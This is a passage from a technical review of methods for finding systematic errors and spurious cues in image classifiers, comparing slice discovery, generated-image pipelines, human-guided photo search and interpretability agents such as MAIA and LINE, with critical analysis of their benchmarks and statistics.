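| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE scores highest on three datasets and ties with GEORGE on the fourth. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 when both parts of the model were trained together. It can't run on an ordinary network, where Domino scored 0.53 on Waterbirds, 0.61 on CelebA, 0.75 on MetaShift and 0.44 on MNIST-Sum.

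HiBug2's scores come from a version that Konforti and colleagues modified. They gave it the correct concept labels instead of tags from a vision-language model, which should raise its scores. They also made it search all classes together, because searching each class separately produced slices too small for Precision@10. Searching all classes together probably lowered its score on Waterbirds. Most birds on water in the validation set are waterbirds, so a slice for "lake" contains few of the landbirds that the classifier gets wrong.

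Part of CB-SLICE's lead may come from using only misclassified images, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. Based on their accuracy figures for Waterbirds, the concept model misclassified about 31 landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Ten images picked at random from each group of errors would include, on average, nine landbirds on water and 2.7 waterbirds on land. That is a Precision@10 of about 0.59, well above the scores of four of the methods in the table.

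CB-SLICE also returned more slices than Domino on CelebA, 16 against two, because Konforti and colleagues chose Domino's number by a general measure of cluster quality. Precision@10 counts the best match for each known slice, so a method that returns 16 slices has many more chances to match than one that returns two. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of slices and the same misclassified images, and would include the simple method of sorting images by label and prediction, which did so well in Domino's own tests.

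### Failures that depend on how objects relate

Tags and clusters describe some object detector failures poorly. A detector may miss bicycles behind a person, or mistake a dumpster for a truck because of its shape. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify which object is hiding the other.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whole sentences that describe possible failures. A language model proposes some from a description of the task, and others come from captions of image regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then judges whether each object or region fits a proposal, and the pipeline converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a matching score between 0 and 1. If the proposal describes a real failure, errors should become more common as the score rises.

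To check this, GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors in a sliding window, and keeps the proposal if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest window makes the rule vulnerable to noise. For example, if a window holds five objects with scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the detector happens to get the last three wrong, the slope is 30. Zhang and colleagues discard windows with too few objects, but the minimum they give as an example would allow five. They also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which is a sounder way to look for a trend. It did about as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77. The slope rule raised F1 by only 3.7% on average compared with simply requiring a high error rate.

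For their tests, they built a benchmark called GESD from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 failure slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. These are the Precision@k results for detection, where k is the number of top images counted:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS (adapted) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
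| HiBug (adapted) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

HiBug is the predecessor of HiBug2. FACTS is a clustering method that first exaggerates a classifier's reliance on spurious features. It can't handle individual objects, so Zhang and colleagues marked an image as wrong if any detection in it was wrong.

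GH-ESD also returned only 102 slices, whose descriptions a person could read in an afternoon, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. A language model compared the descriptions with the known slices and classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices as relevant, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

The benchmark is easier than real use, though. Zhang and colleagues replaced every wrong prediction outside their slices with the correct answer, so the many errors that have no pattern can't mislead a method. Vision researchers also wrote the slices as sentences, which suits a method that proposes sentences. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.62 using only the proposals from general knowledge and 0.21 using only those from the dataset. Most of its success therefore comes from failures that a language model would expect of any detector.

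For segmentation, GH-ESD averaged 0.805, with no other methods for comparison. It scored zero on one of the 21 slices, where the segmentation model missed surfboards because they were on land. Of all the slices, this one is most like the example of a cow on a beach, since the object is outside its usual setting.

On classifiers, Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for both GH-ESD and Domino on Waterbirds. They took most of the figures for other methods from the original papers. Domino scored only 0.53 to 0.72 in the comparison by Konforti and colleagues, who had changed the validation set to contain the same correlation as the training data, leaving only 44 waterbirds on land. Results for the same benchmark and measure can therefore come from tests of very different difficulty.

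The prompts also helped GH-ESD. Its prompt for NICO++, a benchmark of objects in six contexts, names all six, including "dim lighting", "grass" and "water". GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69 on NICO++, while Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27.

### Whether a better slice leads to a better repair

Zhang and colleagues used the discovered slices to choose images for retraining a classifier's last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 88.9% and 90.4% for all four methods they tried, too close to rank them. On CelebA, it was 88.2% with GH-ESD's slices, 82.7% with Domino's and 60.0% with FACTS's, even though Zhang and colleagues report the same Precision@10 on CelebA, 0.90, for Domino and FACTS. The figures come from different runs, but they suggest that Precision@10 is a poor predictor of how useful a slice is for a repair.

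They also retrained a detector on bicycles, giving special weight to images in which a person partly hides a bicycle. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on the same images reached 28.6. But the weighted version used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain its larger gain. Ordinary retraining at the higher rate would show whether it does.

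### Ranking photographs by a proposed cue

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, begin with the cue and then look for errors. They study vision-language models instead of classifiers. For each object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. After filtering the list, they use an object detector, OWLv2, to rank real photographs of the object by how confidently it finds each cue. The gap for a cue is

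gap = accuracy on the K highest-ranked photographs − accuracy on the K lowest-ranked

This approach resembles the spuriosity rankings described earlier, but it uses a detector instead of a network unit, and nobody has to judge which units are spurious. Those rankings found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes, partly because they could only use features that the network's units represented.

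In one example, Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but 83% of unusual settings such as a warehouse. Across the objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue for each object to 67.6% without it. Warning the models about the cue in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

Those averages use the cue with the largest gap, which exaggerates the effect. If the true accuracy is 90% everywhere, K is 100 and GPT-4 proposes 20 irrelevant cues, the largest of the 20 gaps will average about 8 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them. They also had people check the detector, and these people agreed with it about the cue in 93% of the sampled COCO images and 90% of the sampled ImageNet images.

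The vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors, also showed spurious biases when examined without the language model. These biases therefore arise at least partly before the model combines images with text, and language training evidently doesn't remove them.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

Precision@10 is calculated without asking anyone to interpret the slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Nari Johnson and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to look at slices and describe where the model fails. The model was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in COCO, with no deliberately planted faults. The slices came from Domino, a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random.

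Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images and wrote one hypothesis for each slice, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza". For each hypothesis, the researchers then gathered up to 40 photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on the class as a whole. For 44 of the 180 hypotheses, they couldn't find the required minimum of 15 matching photographs.

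| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. But more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong, and a team that acted on a wrong one would have collected photographs to fix a problem its classifier didn't have.

The students couldn't tell whether their hypotheses were right from how uniform a slice looked. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses.

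Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 200 photographs of trains in stations and the model recognises 180 of them (90%), compared with 85% of all trains. A method that groups similar errors may return the 20 it missed. Someone who saw only these 20 would conclude that the model fails on trains in stations, even though it does better on them than on trains overall. The errors may each have a different cause, such as glare or a pillar in front of the engine. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people a more representative sample of the group, or photographs that contradict their hypothesis.

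People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed.

### What labelled photographs leave out

A method that searches existing images can't find a failure that none of them show. If the dataset has no cows on beaches, no clustering or tagging will produce that slice. Rare cases are nearly as hard. GH-ESD proposed that a detector fails on cars mostly hidden by trees but had too few examples to tell. HiBug2 tries to predict failures outside the validation set by substituting tags. Chen and colleagues report performance drops of up to 64.6% on the slices it predicted. Confirming such a prediction still requires finding or making the images, and pipelines that generate their own test images are designed to address this problem.

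Collecting more photographs doesn't show why a classifier fails on a slice. A high error rate on fire hydrants in warehouses may mean that the classifier relies on the background, but the hydrants may also be half hidden behind boxes. Comparing hydrants of similar size and condition would help, but it would control only for differences that somebody had recorded.

CB-SLICE comes closer to a causal test because it changes a concept the model has predicted and recomputes the label, but it doesn't change the image itself. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues found landbirds on a lake whose size the model had wrongly predicted as "medium", and they attribute the classification errors mainly to size. They point out that the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background can't be the whole explanation. However, 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds,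 most of which appear on water, so the model may have learned to infer a bird's size partly from the water around it. Better size labels would not fix that. Testing this would require putting the same bird in front of a forest and checking whether the model still predicts medium size.

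## Finding failures with generated images

If a dataset has no photographs of cows on beaches, a pipeline can generate some images from a text prompt. The prompt also supplies the label, so nobody has to annotate the images. However, the label is only right if the generator follows the prompt. If it generates a horse on the beach instead and the classifier predicts "horse", the pipeline will count a correct prediction as an error.

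### Captioning the mistakes and testing the captions

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, set out the approach that later methods extend or compare themselves with. They used Imagen, a text-to-image model, and Flamingo, a vision-language model that writes captions. To find out when an ImageNet classifier fails on flies, their pipeline works as follows:

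1. Imagen generates many images from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
2. The pipeline sorts the misclassified images by their wrong label and groups similar ones.
3. Flamingo describes the images in short sentences, for example that the fly is on a yellow flower and the background is green.
4. Imagen generates new images from the plain prompt plus the description, and the classifier labels them.
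5. The pipeline keeps the description if the new failure rate is higher than the baseline.
6. It tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives, looking for a shorter description that causes as many failures.

The hypothesis comes from the captioning model, and fresh images test it. A description z passes if

(errors on images generated with z) / (images generated with z) > (errors with the plain prompt) / (images with the plain prompt)

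An error counts only if none of the classifier's top three labels belongs to the same family as the correct label in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, so mistaking a crayfish for a lobster doesn't count.

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three randomly chosen classes and hand-picked one wrong label for each. The table gives the failure rates without and with the description the pipeline found.

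| Correct label | Description | Any error | Wrong label | Errors toward that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

They generated images until 20 had the chosen wrong label. For flies, this took about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and 2,800 with the flower:

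- Plain prompt: 20 / 1,400,000 ≈ 0.0014%
- On a flower: 20 / 2,800 ≈ 0.71%

The classifier confuses flies with bees about 500 times as often when the flies are on flowers. With 20 errors in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 270 to 920, so chance can't explain the difference. But the ratio is so large mainly because the baseline error rate is tiny. The classifier still avoids a serious error on 96% of the flies on flowers.

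The plain images are also much easier than real photographs. On ImageNet's test photographs, the baseline failure rates for the three classes are 16%, 8% and 18%. Failure rates on generated images can show which scenes are harder, but they're poor estimates of how often the classifier will fail in use.

A larger search found 36 more pairs of correct and wrong labels. Some suggest a spurious cue, such as jeeps parked in snow that the classifier labels as snowplows (17.86%, up from 0.30%). Others seem to come from simple resemblance, such as a fluffy white feather boa labeled as a Maltese dog. Two vision transformers, a newer kind of network, also confused flies with bees more often on flowers, but the rates were only 0.023% and 0.0027%.

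### Other generators and real photographs

A failure might depend on some quirk of Imagen's pictures, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with 30 images per prompt from other sources:

| Source | Flies labelled as bees, plain → on a flower | Crayfish labelled as fences, plain → in a net |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0 → 9 | 0 → 4 |
| Google Image Search | 0 → 2 | 0 → 4 |

With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from 4 to 16 for crayfish but only from 1 to 2 for flies. The results on real photographs from Google were in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant alone. Combining the two gives 0 of 60 against 6 of 60, with a p-value of about 0.03.

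They then downloaded the first 100 search results for each prompt in the 36 other pairs and tested five ResNet-50 networks on them. For six pairs, the networks confused the two classes. The clearest case was robins, which the networks labelled as hummingbirds in 1.1% of ordinary photographs and 10.3% of photographs showing them in flight. For the other 30 pairs, the networks never made the expected mistake, with or without the description.

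Wiles and colleagues think that 100 photographs were probably too few. This is plausible for rare errors, but six of the 30 pairs had failure rates between 12.5% and 75% on generated images, and even a 12.5% rate should produce about 12 errors in 100 photographs. Either the search results didn't match the descriptions, or these failures are mostly specific to generated images.

### When the generator makes the mistake

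Wiles and colleagues checked ten images for each of 200 classes to measure how often Imagen generates the wrong object. The wrong object appeared in 3.95% of the images, and 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family, which the pipeline could count as a classifier failure. Porcupine was the only class for which the images were consistently wrong.

Even when a generator's error rate is only 1.45%, its mistakes can make up a large share of the images collected as classifier failures. Suppose Imagen generates 1,000 pictures and draws the wrong object in 15. If the classifier misclassifies 3% of the other 985, that adds about 30 real errors, so a third of the apparent failures would be the generator's.

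The check also covered only plain prompts, and longer ones are harder for an image generator to follow. A prompt for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker. The result on flies could also come from images that don't match their prompt. The classifier labels 1 in 139 pictures of a fly on a flower as "bee", but Imagen may draw a bee that often, since many of the insects on flowers in the web photographs it was trained on are bees. Generating more images can't rule this out, but a person could by looking at the 20 pictures. If the Google photographs really show flies, they don't have this problem, so even two mistakes in 30 are useful evidence.

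If a generated picture of a lemon is labelled "saltshaker", every good classifier will be marked wrong, so agreement between classifiers doesn't show that a failure is real. Wiles and colleagues used captions of difficult photographs to generate 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 got wrong and 9,536 that a vision transformer got wrong. For each set, a second network of the same type also misclassified 77% to 78% of the images, and networks with more extensive pretraining misclassified 39% to 61%. They conclude that the failures are general, but some of this agreement may come from wrong labels.

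Besides the problem of wrong labels, the pipeline can miss failures because it starts from a plain prompt and only explores scenes that the generator tends to produce. The total failure rate is 8.15% for images of Persian cats in snow, compared with 0.64% for those on a green background. The pipeline found the green background but missed the snow, which Wiles and colleagues tested by hand.

### Searching combinations that an expert lists

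*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptAttack, which tests a classifier on generated images of scenes chosen in advance. An expert supplies all the hypotheses by listing the dimensions that matter for the application and the possible values of each. For minivans, the dimensions were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. PromptAttack turns combinations of these values into prompts, generates 16 images for each prompt and ranks the combinations by the classifier's scores.

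The five dimensions allow 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack tests only 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values from any three dimensions occurs at least once. For example, "rear view, orange, snowy" is guaranteed to appear, but not with every size and background.

Naming the attributes in the prompt makes rare scenes appear more often. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 car images with a plain prompt and 40,000 with prompts that covered 100 combinations of colour, background and car type equally. By CLIP's estimate, the rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the plain-prompt images. With prompts that named the attributes, every combination made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% each in an even spread.

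PromptAttack uses the median score of the 16 images to limit the effect of pictures that show the wrong object. Up to seven such pictures can't lower the median below the lowest score among the correct ones. But the median can also hide a real failure that affects fewer than half the images. If most of the pictures are wrong, the method reports a false failure, and Metzen and colleagues see no reliable way to detect this without a person.

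The method was tested on 20 car classifiers with planted errors, such as failing on one combination of car type, colour and background. With 16 or more images per combination, it usually ranked the planted combination at or near the top. It did much worse when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion 2 than when they came from version 1.5, which the paper attributes to version 1.5 following prompts more faithfully.

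The method found that ImageNet classifiers can misclassify small orange minivans as snowplows when the images show them from behind, in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer made this error on 300 of 1,000 new images. Changing only one attribute at a time didn't cause the error, so a method that varies attributes one at a time would miss it.

Two checks suggest that the pictures show minivans. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of one set of images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of them that way. If a quarter of the pictures had shown snowplows, the better network would presumably have labelled them as snowplows too. Metzen and colleagues also selected 16 matching real photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and the networks labelled 6 to 8 of them as snowplows.

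ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on 6 of the 16 photographs (38%), but on only 1% of the generated images. The photographs must have differed from the generated images in some way that affected the model's predictions, such as the amount of snow or the shape of the vans. These results support the claim that the failure exists outside generated images, but they also show that the failure rate on generated images can be far from the rate on real ones.

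Metzen and colleagues also looked for a racist error previously seen in a commercial photo service, which labelled Black people as apes. They varied age, gender, region of origin, hair and background in generated pictures of people and tested two networks on them. The networks labelled most groups correctly, but the worst prompts, including one for an old African man with long hair, led to the label "ape" in up to 25% of images. The result still needs confirmation on real photographs, because the generator may draw some groups less accurately than others.

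### Changing one thing in a real photograph

When the pipeline starts from a real photograph, the label is already known. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) captions each test photograph and uses a small language model to change one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture. An image editor based on Stable Diffusion then makes the same change in the photograph. If the classifier recognises a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers, the breed of the dogs has affected its answer.

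The language model proposes changes without information about where the classifier fails. To find patterns, the pipeline clusters similar edits and identifies the clusters that change the classifier's confidence most. The patterns it found for a ResNet-50 include the effect of dog breed on "dog sled" and of background colour on "howler monkey".

LANCE uses several filters against bad edits. It rejects a caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct label, and it uses CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same way as the caption. As a control, LANCE passes each photograph through the editor without changing the caption. Accuracy on these copies was within half a point of accuracy on the original photographs for all four classifiers, so the editor alone doesn't explain the errors.

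The control can't detect an edit that removes the object, though. For the class "space bar", one edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge 50 of the edited images, and in 95% of the judgements, people found the original label still plausible.

That leaves about 5% with a wrong label, which is a lot compared with the drops in accuracy. If a classifier is right on 79.9% of the originals and the edits don't confuse it at all, wrong labels on 5% of the images would still lower its measured accuracy by about 4 points:

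| Classifier | Original accuracy | After edits | Drop in points | Drop that 5% wrong labels could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 81.2% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 48.3% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Prabhu and colleagues consider the confounding small because bad edits are rare, but it could account for ConvNeXt's entire drop. The 5% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 images. A person would need to check the labels of the misclassified images to determine how much of the drop comes from bad edits.

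Image edits can also change attributes that the caption edit didn't mention. When LANCE replaced "woman" with "lifeguard" in a caption, the image editor also changed the person's apparent gender, and when it replaced "people" with "athletes", the editor changed their apparent race. PEEL's editor had similar problems. An audit that relied on such image pairs could misidentify which attribute caused the classifier's response.

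### A person searching real photographs

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposes AdaVision, which retrieves photographs instead of generating images and keeps a person involved throughout. A user enters a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B. The user marks a few of the classifier's answers as right or wrong and discards photographs that don't fit. The next search combines the description with the photographs that caused errors, so it returns more pictures like them. GPT-3 suggests further topics, and the user chooses which to pursue.

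The user sees the photographs that become evidence of a failure, so they will probably notice a picture of the wrong object. This takes a little human time. In sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, 40 participants found nearly twice as many errors with AdaVision as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve participants found at least two separate failure topics with AdaVision, while only one did with the plain search. Participants found, for instance, that a large vision transformer tends to predict "microwave" when an image shows a kitchen counter.

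Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with the slice discovery method Domino by taking 30 descriptions from each and collecting up to 50 new photographs per description. The table excludes descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the right object, which were a third to nearly two thirds of Domino's.

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
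| Plain class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% to 8.6% | 20.4% to 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because the new photographs came from LAION-5B, which its users had searched, while Domino used ImageNet. But the failures also occurred outside LAION-5B. In a related test, ViT-H/14 misclassified 27.4% of the new LAION-5B photographs and 23.3% of photographs from Google. Fine-tuning on 600 photographs from the AdaVision topics cut these failure rates to 8.8% and 9.4% without lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

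Gao and colleagues point out that their failure rates are orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from Wiles and colleagues' stricter definition of an error, but a more important reason is probably that AdaVision's users keep refining a topic until it produces many errors. AdaVision is limited by the photograph collection it searches. CLIP also retrieves complex scenes less reliably, and LAION-5B is a poor source for medical or satellite images.

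### Counterfactual images from a foundation model

Both generators and photo searches need someone or something to put the suspected cue into words. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, take their hypotheses from directions inside a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP. A dictionary supplies thousands of directions v in CLIP's vector space that may correspond to things like rail tracks. Their method, DiDAE, moves an image's vector z along one direction,

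z′ = z + δv

and an image decoder turns z′ back into a picture. If the direction stands for rail tracks, the new picture should be the same scene with tracks added or removed.

DiDAE finds the directions that matter to a classifier by first fitting a linear approximation to its scores, P(z) = w·z + b, with an ℓ1 penalty that leaves only a few directions. A step of size δ along a direction v changes P by δ(w·v). Suppose P is 2 and w·v is 0.5. Reversing the approximation's answer then takes a step of at least 4 in the negative direction. If the validation images only support a step of 3 that way, DiDAE skips this direction for this image. Otherwise, it generates the picture and runs the real classifier on it. A "verified flip" requires that the classifier's answer changes and that applying CLIP to the new picture confirms a move in the intended direction.

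The check makes a large difference. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on data in which a jet of water marked the fireboats. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, and 92 of them passed the check, more than for any other direction. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second by the approximation alone, with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 of them passed.

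A person then compares pictures from before and after the change and decides whether each direction is a legitimate cue. For ImageNet, the first author did this. A verified flip confirms that the intended direction moved, but the object may have disappeared or something else may have changed too. On a classifier for freight and passenger cars, DiDAE reported rail tracks as a new spurious cue for "freight car". But the edits often rebuilt the whole scene, and many left tracks with no car. The classifier had only two labels, so the label "freight car" for an empty track suggests that tracks count as evidence for that label. It does not show that the classifier would mislabel a passenger car on tracks.

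On real photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Bender and colleagues used the edited pictures to retrain it with counterfactual knowledge distillation, and its average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. One photograph in a group of 28 changes this average by 0.9 points, so the improvement is equivalent to classifying about one more photograph correctly. The planted water jet gives clearer evidence that the method can lead to a useful repair, since accuracy on boats without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

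## How agents compare with fixed pipelines

Nobody yet knows whether an agent finds more biases in image classifiers than a fixed pipeline does on the same budget. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's choice of units with ℓ1 selection, random selection and captions. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with other agents and a MILAN-style captioner. Neither paper tests its agent against slice discovery or a generated-image pipeline. CB-SLICE, GH-ESD and MD-PEEL are newer than MAIA, but the papers that propose them don't compare them with an agent either.

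The closest direct evidence comes from a narrower task, describing what single units respond to, where methods that use less compute than MAIA have done at least as well.

### MAIA against cheaper ways to describe a unit

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran MAIA and four cheaper methods on two networks and paid crowd workers to help grade the descriptions. The workers didn't rate the descriptions directly. They marked which images contained the thing described, and the researchers calculated how well those marks matched the unit's activations. If aᵢ is the activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 when the image contains the thing described and 0 otherwise, the score is the correlation

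ρ = average over all images of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

where ā and c̄ are averages and σₐ and σ_c are standard deviations. A description has to fit the unit's weak and moderate responses as well as its strongest ones to score well.

Paying three workers to mark every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per description. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by using two workers and 90 images, with SigLIP used to favour the images likely to affect the correlation most. The whole study covered 100 random units in each network and cost $720.

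| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA, using GPT-4o | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

The first two columns don't use SigLIP to correct the workers' mistakes. The overall average also includes results that do.

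Linear Explanations, which here picks one concept from a fixed list, beats MAIA by about 0.057 on both networks. If the two methods' errors are independent, that is 3.3 standard errors on ResNet-50 and 2.3 on ViT-B/16. MAIA's gap to CLIP-Dissect is about 0.03 and could be due to chance. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so it may have an advantage when SigLIP is also used for grading, but it leads in the first two columns as well.

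Oikarinen and colleagues think MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly because they focus on the images with the highest activations and describe them too specifically, and because their descriptions vary a lot in quality. The first explanation is consistent with the rule in MAIA's prompt about rising activations. It could also explain why MAIA looked better in its own paper, where the tests mostly covered strong responses.

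None of the methods describes units well by this measure. A description with a correlation of 0.195 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the shortfall comes from the workers, who made mistakes on about 13% of the images in a pilot study.

MAIA was also the slowest method. Describing a full layer of ResNet-50, with 2,048 units, takes about 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, an hour with Linear Explanations and 255 hours with MAIA. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA on only 100 of these units, so the 255 hours are presumably an extrapolation, at about 7.5 minutes per unit. GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of ViT-B/16. These costs include second attempts for about 10 and 20 units, respectively, whose first run ended without a description. Newer language models would probably fail less often, but finding out whether they also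 describe units better would require repeating the study.

### A simpler loop

LINE, the method that Zaigrajew and colleagues propose, also lets a language model learn from earlier results, but it always runs the same kind of experiment:

1. It scores the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the unit's average activation on 50 photographs of each class. The five best names and five random ones go on a scoreboard.
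2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names and scores and proposes one new concept.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and their average activation becomes its score.
4. LINE updates the scoreboard and repeats steps 2 and 3, ten times in all. Then it tests one concept that summarises the top three, and returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

LINE falls between a fixed pipeline and an agent. It uses its results to choose which concept to try next, but it can't decide to edit an image or compare two scenes. Its language model receives only concept names and scores, not the images.

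Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on six networks with CoSy, a benchmark that measures how often a generated image of the described concept activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, which helps LINE. LINE still came first overall in an automated version of the correlation test, which uses no generated images. It averaged 0.047, slightly above the 0.041 of Describe-and-Dissect.

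The LINE paper discusses MAIA only as related work and reports no scores for it. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than MAIA in the crowdsourced study and lower than LINE in the LINE paper, but this is weak evidence that LINE is better than MAIA, because CLIP-Dissect's own scores differ greatly between the two studies. On the automated correlation test, it scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 in the crowdsourced study and at most 0.066 on the same kind of network in the LINE paper.

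LINE isn't clearly faster than MAIA either. It takes about 380 to 530 seconds per unit on data-centre graphics processors, with 88% of that time spent generating images. Its main practical advantages are that it runs on freely available models without fees and that its scoreboard shows how it arrived at a description.

### What a good description says about bias

A description can score well and still miss a spurious feature. In an invented example, a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 100 of cows, 90 of them on grass, and another 300 of grass without a cow. A unit responds only to grass. The wrong description "cow" would have a correlation of 0.45 with this unit, more than twice the average of the best method in the crowdsourced study. "Grass" would score 1, so it would rank higher if a method proposed it. But if the only grass in the collection were under cows, "cow" would score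 0.95.

CoSy can make the same mistake if its generator draws most cows in meadows. MAIA can tell the two descriptions apart by testing images of cows in other places, but neither CoSy nor the correlation test specifically rewards this check.

Someone must also decide whether the feature is legitimate for the class. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied LINE to features from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that already separates features that are part of the object from spurious ones. For the class "seat belt", LINE named three of the five spurious features "car mirror", which suggests that the classifier relies on the inside of the car. For "patio", the names included "sliding door", which is plausible, but also "ipod" and "oxcart", which would be of little use to an auditor. *AnyBottle* warns that a classifier can use even a well-named concept for the wrong reason, so a person should compare the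 names with what they know about the task.

Better descriptions don't necessarily lead to better repairs. MILAN scored lowest of eight methods on both networks in an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, but its captions led to a better choice of dog-breed units than GPT-4V's did. Results on units also have little bearing on SAIA, which doesn't describe units.

### Data, coverage and cost

The three approaches need different things and can miss different failures:

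| | Agents (MAIA and SAIA) | Slice discovery | Generated-image pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Unlabelled photographs, an image generator and an editor | Labelled photographs not used in training | A class name or a list of attributes; for LANCE, labelled photographs |
| Access to internals | Activations to study units, only scores to study a class | Usually only predictions; activations for GEORGE, a concept model for CB-SLICE | Usually only predictions or scores |
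| Open-endedness | High, but the prompts suggest what to look for | Limited to what the photographs show and the tags or captions can express | From a fixed list in PromptAttack to free captions in the pipeline of Wiles and colleagues |
| Test of cause | Can change one thing in an image, but may skip this | None on the images themselves | Edited photographs in LANCE, otherwise new images with the cue in the prompt |
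| Coverage | One unit or concept per run, often one explanation | Every class in the dataset at once | The chosen classes, in scenes the generator can draw |
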